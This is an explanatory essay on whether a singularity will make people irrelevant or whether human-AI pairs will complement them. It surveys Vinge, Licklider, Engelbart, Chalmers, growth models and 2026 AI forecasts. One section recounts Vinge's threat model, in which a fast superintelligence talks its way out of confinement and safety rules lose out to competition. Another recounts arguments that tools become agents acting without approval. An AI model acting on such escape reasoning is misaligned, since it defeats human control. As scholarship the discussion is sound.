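# The singularity and the human-AI pair: will machines make people irrelevant or complement them?

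## What do the singularity and the human-AI pair each claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence advances so fast that people can't follow or direct it. The proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. If that happened, people might soon have nothing to add to science, industry or government. A rival account focuses on the human-AI pair, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system working on one task. Many writers call this pair a centaur. Defenders of this account hold that people have long done their thinking together with their tools, and that better machines strengthen the pair without replacing the person.

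The two views overlap. The mathematician who made the singularity famous devoted a large part of his essay to human-computer teams. The psychologist who first described a human-computer partnership expected that machines would eventually not need the human partner.

### Two roads to the singularity

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he wrote. He prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

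Vinge argues that greater intelligence speeds up problem-solving. Animals adapt to new problems roughly as fast as natural selection works, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence greater than ours would bring a similar jump in speed, and since it could build a still more intelligent successor in less time, the jumps would come closer and closer together. Vinge took this idea of runaway improvement from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in conversation even earlier, but apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge reserved it for the arrival of superhuman minds.

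Vinge did not think that people could keep such minds under control. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers, he argued, would surely find, over some years of its own time, a piece of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. That example assumes only a difference in speed, which is the milder case. Vinge expected the minds that mattered to differ from ours in kind, whereas a dog's mind running very fast would still be a dog's mind. He did not expect built-in rules to work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted model. If he was wrong about the singularity, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

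Readers often forget that only one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence in Vinge's essay is a computer that becomes superhuman by itself. A large network might become superhuman together with its users, interfaces might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge called the network and interface routes "Intelligence Amplification" and thought them probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. The projects he wanted included chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and decision programs that would take guidance from the user as well as give it. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might reach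 the singularity before anything else. He also discussed physically merging people with machines by linking brains directly to computers.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route, but he could not show that it was. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He saw the human-AI pair as another route to the singularity, so evidence that people and machines work well together does not count against his forecast.

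### A partnership with an expected end

The founding text of the human-AI pair is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He modeled the pair on the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

Licklider's evidence was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. When he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, he spent several hours putting the figures into comparable form and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the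 clerical work was feasible. He knew that a sample of one proves little, but the study explains the division of labour he went on to propose.

People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events for which the computer had no routine. Licklider noted that each such event is rare, but the chance that one of them will occur is often too large to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though with "a clearly secondary status".

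Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex technical systems, and he conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone, partly to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for AI. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". Licklider and Vinge disagree about how long the partnership lasts and how much it achieves, but hardly about what could follow it.

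Licklider also warned that a system with people in it can look like a partnership without being one. In some large control systems, he wrote, the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. They were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. He called such systems "humanly extended machines", borrowing a phrase.

### The person and the tools as one system

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI in California, set out in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He argued for improving the whole system of a person together with the language, artifacts (physical tools, including computers) and methods they have been trained to use. Someone with the same brain but none of this training cannot drive through traffic or call a committee meeting.

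His best-known illustration is an architect working at a screen about three feet across, with a computer that Engelbart called the "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, enters wall heights and floor thicknesses, and asks for a view from the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto that road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart said explicitly that he did not mean to raise anyone's native intelligence. He thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the system as a whole and came from the way its parts fit together. He called this "synergism", an effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. This is a looser idea than the measured synergy that later researchers look for.

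Engelbart also proposed a self-improving loop. He recommended that research start with tools for computer programmers, because the researchers would be programming too, and each better tool would speed up work on the next. This is close to an intelligence explosion, but with people still part of the loop. Licklider expected the human-computer partnership to last for an interim period, while Engelbart expected its gains to continue until every contributing discipline stopped advancing.

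Later writers have treated the two texts as rival schools. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the machine as colleague to Licklider and the machine as tool to Engelbart. A designer building a tool tries to keep control and responsibility with the user, while one building a colleague gives the machine initiative and must then settle who answers for a joint mistake. The original texts only partly support this contrast. Licklider did want people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". But Tong calls the partnership "co-equal", which does not fit Licklider's plan for people to set the goals and judge the results. Engelbart's clerk is as much a junior colleague as a tool, and Engelbart credited Licklider's paper as an important forerunner.

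### Augmentation, synergy and automation

Suppose a letter contains twenty typing errors. The writer alone finds twelve, and a checking program alone finds fifteen. If the writer uses the program but rejects some of its correct warnings and ends up with fourteen, that is augmentation, because the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone, so fourteen is too few. The pair would achieve synergy with eighteen, for example, if the writer accepted the program's fifteen corrections and caught three errors it missed, such as "form" where the letter needed "from". If the program corrects the letter and sends it without anyone reading it, that is automation.

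Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone drew this distinction between augmentation and synergy in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of experiments, and applied it to experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). To measure augmentation, they subtract the person's average score from the pair's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread, with a correction for small samples. For synergy, they instead subtract the score of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, the pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better performer. The same kind of teamwork can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline,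 and most of the comparisons can't test for synergy because the AI wasn't tested alone.

The way that review was produced shows roughly what AI systems can do in December 2026. AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little or no human input, carried out every stage. They followed citations from paper to paper, screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for full review, accepted 420 and extracted the figures for analysis. An agent given a complex task can also start copies of itself, give each a part and combine the results. The people who ran the review chose the question, registered the rules in advance, gathered the starting set of papers and checked samples of thirty papers at each of three stages. They warn that agents can still miss a study or misread a design. The agents decided which papers met the criteria that people had written. Licklider would have recognised the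 human share of this work, but he would have expected people to do more of the judging.

### Four questions and four accounts

Debates about the singularity and the pair tend to run together four questions that can have different answers.

What counts as the thinker depends on where we draw the boundary of a mind, and a contest between people and machines cannot settle that alone. An architect and a computer clerk might form one thinker even if some other machine designed better buildings. What performs best has to be measured task by task, using the distinction between augmentation and synergy. Whose work is worth paying for depends on cost and scarcity as well as skill, so a person may keep a wage after a machine has become better at the job, or lose one while still adding a little. Who decides depends on who has effective control, meaning the ability to understand and change an outcome,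 and formal authority is not enough to provide it. An operator can sit at the controls of one of Licklider's humanly extended machines without having much effective control.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In the letter example, the program may be the better proofreader while the writer still decides whether to send the letter. Someone can agree with Vinge about performance but not about control, or think that human-AI pairs work best today but doubt that anyone will pay for the human's work.

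Two other accounts are physical merger, which would join the machine to the brain, and the mixed society, which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect intelligence to grow through shifting groups of people and agents, and think the idea of a single ascending mind is almost certainly wrong.

| | Singularity | Human-AI pair | Physical merger | Mixed society |
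|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the thinker? | A machine more intelligent than any person | The person together with the machine | A person with a computer linked to the brain | A changing group of people and AI agents |
| What performs best? | The machine alone, by a growing margin | The pair, while each member supplies something the other lacks | The enhanced person | A well-organised group |
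| Whose work is worth paying for? | That of a shrinking elite, and eventually perhaps nobody's | That of people who frame problems and judge results | That of enhanced people | That of whoever fills a role well, person or agent |
| Who decides? | The machine | The person | Enhanced people, with everyone else dependent on their goodwill | Institutions in which people and AI systems check one another |

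The row on pay involves the most inference, though Vinge does address employment. He expected productive work to become the domain of an ever smaller elite, and saw this as the arrival of true technological unemployment. Engelbart called human problem-solving possibly the most important resource a society has, which implies high pay for it only as long as machines cannot supply the same thing more cheaply. Evans and colleagues insist that people will keep a place in the institutions they describe. But they also write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, as a court needs a judge and a jury whoever they are. That principle alone does not reserve any paid role for a person.

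## Why might machine intelligence leave people behind?

Of the four accounts, the singularity depends most on a single argument, which Vinge took from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Human intelligence "would be left far behind", and people would never need to invent anything else.

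Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this only as a warning. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. An account in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave this condition out. For the machines of his own day, Good accepted much the same division of labour as Licklider, with machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people better at imagination. His argument begins once machines have caught up in imagination too.

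### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into steps that a critic can deny one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

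1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Vinge's thirty years. He also qualified each premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a ban on the research.

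Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose objected that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do, and John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only intelligent behaviour, because a machine that understood nothing could still outdo people at engineering and build its own successor. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the brain can still reject the premise, though Chalmers saw little evidence for that view.

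Whether people can go beyond human-level AI depends on the method they use to reach it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents can't get better at it to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately is limited too, because it only produces a better copy of that brain. Chalmers therefore required an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He counted machine learning as a likely example, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies use machine learning to build today's leading systems. To deny that an extendible method would lead beyond human-level AI, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build.

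Chalmers thought critics had their best chance against amplification. It rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could manage only a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, which could manage only 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation would still improve on the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent systems were not much better designers.

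Chalmers answered that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person who designs nothing important. The comparison is weak evidence because Turing drew on generations of mathematics and worked with other engineers, so it doesn't isolate what his extra ability achieved. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

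Other critics doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about a talk Chalmers gave, complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, as above, but the definitions assume a scale of intelligence. Chalmers admitted that the choice of scale matters, and that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restated the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires one self-improving ability, such as programming, where better programmers can write still better programmers, and it requires the abilities people care about to rise along with it.

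This version is easier to defend, but it leaves more room for people to contribute alongside machines. Chalmers thought the link plausible for science but doubtful for wisdom. If he is right, people might still contribute in other areas after an explosion in programming ability, at least until the machines learned to build other machines with the missing abilities.

Chalmers thought that an intelligence explosion would most likely be stopped, if at all, by people or the machines themselves choosing not to build the next generation. He had discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The consensus was that the US government would not impose one, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed the technology first.

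### How fast would the gap grow?

A simple growth model makes the dispute over proportionality more exact:

dI/dt = cI^r

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, t is time in years, and dI/dt is the rate at which I rises. The constant c sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly current intelligence speeds up further improvement. Let I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1 a year, so that intelligence initially grows at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of r.

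| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 1, intelligence doubles about every seven years, forever. This is roughly the proportionality thesis with generations of equal length. If more intelligent machines also finish their designs sooner, r rises above 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and infinitely many doublings occur within twenty years. With r = 0.5, the doublings slow down, with the first taking 8.3 years and the second 11.7.

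Chalmers quotes a version of the runaway case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computers double in speed after every two years of their designers' work, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. That infinite result shows that the model has broken down, since physics limits both speed and intelligence. But Chalmers argues that the human brain is probably nowhere near those limits.

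In the r = 0.5 column, there is no explosion, but machine intelligence still quadruples in twenty years and keeps rising. If human intelligence stays where it is, machines will eventually pass it at any value of r in the table, and r determines how much time people have to adapt. However, a fixed r can't represent a ceiling, such as the 21 per cent limit in the example of shrinking improvements.

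*Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, such as the general intelligence of artificial agents; accelerating growth in that quantity; and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The model concerns only the growth, and fast growth by itself does not amount to a singularity.

Several things could lower r. Innovators use up the easy ideas first, as IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains, although a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which tends to raise r. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research as an economic process, includes this as a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. A million copies of an AI researcher might therefore make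 far less than a million times the progress of one.

Scarce computing power could matter more. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and more intelligence does not automatically supply more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power at leading AI companies, which measures how far one can stand in for the other. If it is high, cleverer researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is zero, more research labour doesn't help without more computing power, just as extra bakers don't help a bakery that has only one oven. Their main model gave a high value, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave a value of about zero.

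The same data therefore support either an explosion driven by software alone or a bottleneck. The paper describes its figures for research computing and wages as limited and calls for randomised trials. If its second model is right, r for software research with a fixed stock of chips would be close to zero. In the growth model, intelligence would then rise by a steady 0.1 a year and reach 3 in year 20.

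Companies, however, keep adding chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by about a factor of three each year. The hardware growth comes largely from spending, so in the model it would raise c and leave r unchanged. Progress can therefore speed up for as long as investors keep paying, even if gains in intelligence contribute only weakly to further gains.

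### The slow member of the pair

A faster and more intelligent machine might make a better partner, so none of this yet shows that the person must be removed from the pair. But the pair's speed is limited by how fast the person can do their part.

Suppose a project would take a person 100 days. In the pair, a share s of the work stays at human speed, and the machine does the rest k times faster. The total speed-up is

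1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.1 and k = 100, the person's part takes 10 days and the machine's part takes 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and the speed-up is about 9.2. Even with an infinitely fast machine, the person's part would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never pass 10. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors will speed up a program.

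A competitor might now give the whole project to the machine. If the machine can do the person's tenth of the work as well as the person does, and at the machine's usual speed, the comparison is as follows.

| Machine's speed (k) | Speed-up of the pair | Speed-up without the person | Advantage of removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 times |
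| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 101 times |

When the machine's speed rises from 100 to 1,000, the human-AI pair becomes about 8 per cent faster, while the competitor becomes ten times faster. A company that would accept a delay of a few days while its machines are slow may not accept one that makes it a hundred times slower than a rival. It could hire more people and run more projects at once, but no project would finish sooner.

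*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same problem for society as a whole. If technology advanced ten times faster but people did not speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed delays. In the United States, the regulator's advisers met to discuss Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least fifteen days' public notice.

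The argument is weaker where other parts of the work are also slow. Suppose the person takes 10 per cent of the original time, laboratory experiments that nobody can speed up take 40 per cent, and a machine does the remaining half 100 times faster. Handing the person's part to the machine now makes the project only about 1.2 times faster, because the experiments still take as long as before. The competitive pressure should therefore be strongest in mathematics and software and weaker in drug development or particle physics.

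It also matters whether the person's tenth of the work is worth waiting for. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier. If the person catches a mistake that would ruin the project, the faster competitor loses. The table leaves out this possibility, and experiments are needed to find out whether a pair beats the machine alone.

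The human share of a pair's work could also shrink. If people do 1 per cent of the work (s = 0.01) and machines do the rest 100 times faster (k = 100), the speed-up is about 50, but the person now spends one day on a project that used to take 100 days and has much less chance to understand it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this shrinkage by assuming that each 1 per cent advance in technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. How long the pair lasts then depends on that percentage.

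Chalmers expected a similar outcome for people who improve their own brains. He thought brain implants, or sufficiently sophisticated tools in their environment, could take people beyond present human intelligence and even start an intelligence explosion. But biological tissue is slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can think, so he expected any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage".

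### From tools to agents

Some people hope to avoid all this by building only tools. A tool AI classifies, predicts or advises and leaves every action to a person, while an agent AI acts on its own. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose the competition because an agent can act without waiting for approval, which makes it worth more to its owner. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can decide which examples to study, or how to adjust its own training, should learn more than one that can't.

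*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be unusually good at getting things done, so the best plan may well be to let it pursue the goal. A person who follows that advice ends up with an agent. Despite the papers' titles, neither argument requires a program to have desires.

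Commercial demand is another reason. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an essay on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. Chalmers had seen the same problem with deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. He thought this might be a useful first step but was unlikely to be stable in the long run, because sooner or later someone would build a system without the limits.

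Defenders of tools have two good replies. First, most of the intelligence in present systems comes from training very large models to predict existing data, which involves no action in the world. An agent can be a thin layer on top of such a model, so a tool need not be much less intelligent than an agent. Second, a system can do more than give advice and still be supervised. A program that chooses its own training examples has far less autonomy than one that runs a company, and a trading firm can let software act by itself within tight limits.

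Gwern was right that people would build agents. Agents screened thousands of papers for the review of human-AI experiments, work that would have needed a person at every step if it had been done with a tool. But people chose the review's question and set its rules, so the agents reduced the human share of the work without removing it. This fits the second reply better than it fits a general rule that tools give way to full autonomy.

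### How soon?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a survey it ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

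The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects something similar much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, so differing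 definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 per cent.

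They then tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their own work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but several rely on the same METR estimate or on what company staff say about themselves. The group also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

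The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. In August, before the November shift, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change.

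The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is also only an indirect test of the human-AI pair. The group places it at roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This compares machines alone with people alone, so reaching that point would not show that machines alone do better than machines working with people, which is the comparison needed to judge synergy.

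Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

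The institute's panel had the same difficulty during the survey. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

Most of these comparisons concern tests and mathematics, which are easier to score than whole occupations. Todd adds that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

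## Can a person and a machine form one thinker?

Some philosophers think we draw the line between people and machines in the wrong place. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a tool outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. If they are right, someone working closely with an AI system may be a single thinker with a biological part and an electronic part. According to a footnote, the authors are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", which means that Chalmers, who later set out the premises of the intelligence explosion, was less convinced than Clark.

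### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine rotating a shape 90 degrees, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, instead of imagining the rotation. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would call the implant's work thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. The dispute is over whether that difference matters.

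Philosophers call this reasoning the parity principle. When something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

The argument about beliefs uses two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook, which he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto with an identical brain, but with "51st Street" in his notebook, would walk to the wrong street because he would have a different belief about where the museum is.

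Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it meets three conditions: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he believes what he reads as soon as he reads it. Otto also consciously accepted each entry in the past, but they doubt that belief requires this, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. They did not claim that Otto's consciousness extends into the notebook, but much of what the brain does when people remember or speak is also unconscious.

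### Connected to a mind, or part of it?

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that all this shows only that Otto's brain and notebook affect each other. A brain stops working within minutes without oxygen from the lungs, but nobody thinks the lungs are part of a person's memory. Adams and Aizawa called the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which means inferring from a causal connection between two things (coupling) that one is part of the other (constitution). They once suggested that Clark's view would imply that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 when it is coupled to a mathematician.

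They also proposed two marks of real thinking that the notebook lacks. Brain states, they argued, have meaning of their own, while ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed on it. Human memory also has quirks, such as retaining the beginning and end of a spoken list best, while a notebook keeps every line equally well.

Clark replied that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. A neuron belongs to a mind because of what it does in a larger system, and a pencil might too. This answers the joke, but it doesn't explain why the notebook counts and the lungs don't. For that, Clark needs the parity principle, under which the notebook counts because it supplies the address, as memory would, whereas the lungs only supply energy. He also pointed out that people can work through a logical argument by picturing overlapping circles, which is plainly thinking even though the circles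 have their meaning only by convention. Nor does memory require the quirks of human recall, since a creature that recalled every item on a list equally well would still have a memory.

Later defenders relied less on the likeness between tools and brains. *From computers to cultivation* contrasts parity with a "complementarity principle", which lets a tool count as part of a thinking process because it adds something the brain does differently. Pencil and paper help people multiply large numbers because written figures stay in place. This principle suits AI better, since a chatbot works nothing like Otto's memory.

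A critic can accept all these facts and still say that the tools a mind uses are not part of it. This view is called embedded cognition, and *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* compares it with the extended mind. Both sides agree that Otto would get lost without his notebook, so no test of his performance could decide between them. In a doctoral thesis, O'Regan concluded that the debate had stagnated because insisting on the brain's own kind of meaning prevents anyone from settling it, and advised defenders of the extended mind to look for a different definition of the mental.

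### A crew and its instruments

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins avoided the question of where one person's mind ends by studying a whole crew. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described how the navigation team of a US Navy ship he called the *Palau* worked out the ship's position every few minutes when it was near land. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted landmarks and read their bearings. They reported these by telephone to a third, who wrote them in a log, and a fourth drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The instruments turned difficult geometry into easy acts such as lining up an arm on a protractor. Hutchins argued that the crew and instruments together computed the position, and that this larger system had abilities none of its members had.

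On one voyage the ship's gyrocompass failed, and the team had to add four numbers for every bearing. Suppose the magnetic compass showed a heading of 70 degrees, the ship's metal threw it off by 3 degrees, and magnetic north differed from true north by 14 degrees. A landmark 30 degrees to the right of the bow would then have a true bearing of 70 + 3 + 14 + 30 = 117 degrees. The sailors fumbled at first and kept changing who added what. After a few dozen bearings, they had settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic that nobody had planned.

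Hutchins's approach is called distributed cognition. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, the extended mind thesis is about when a tool is part of one person's mind, while distributed cognition is about how people, tools and established practices share the work. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot is part of such a system whether or not the chatbot is part of the student's mind. A researcher can then study who sets the goal, who proposes ideas and who checks them.

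### A chatbot and an unattended agent

A lawyer drafting a contract might consult a chatbot about every sentence. The chatbot is easy to reach and she uses it constantly, but the condition of trust is harder to meet. If she reads each suggestion critically, as she should, she doesn't accept it automatically the way Otto accepts his notes. If she stops checking, she meets the condition, so she and the chatbot would best fit Clark and Chalmers's description of a single thinker when she no longer contributes her judgement.

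But Clark and Chalmers set that condition for beliefs, and drafting is a process. The lawyer may try out a phrase to see whether it fits, much as a Tetris player turns a shape, and the parity principle could count this as thinking even if she rejects the phrase. Unlike the notebook, the chatbot also produces sentences that its user has never thought of or accepted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for such cases, which fall between creation that a person steers from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. For example, the lawyer may have intended only a clause about late payment, and decided what it should say after seeing the chatbot's version.

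The chatbot's maker can also change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and left the answer open.

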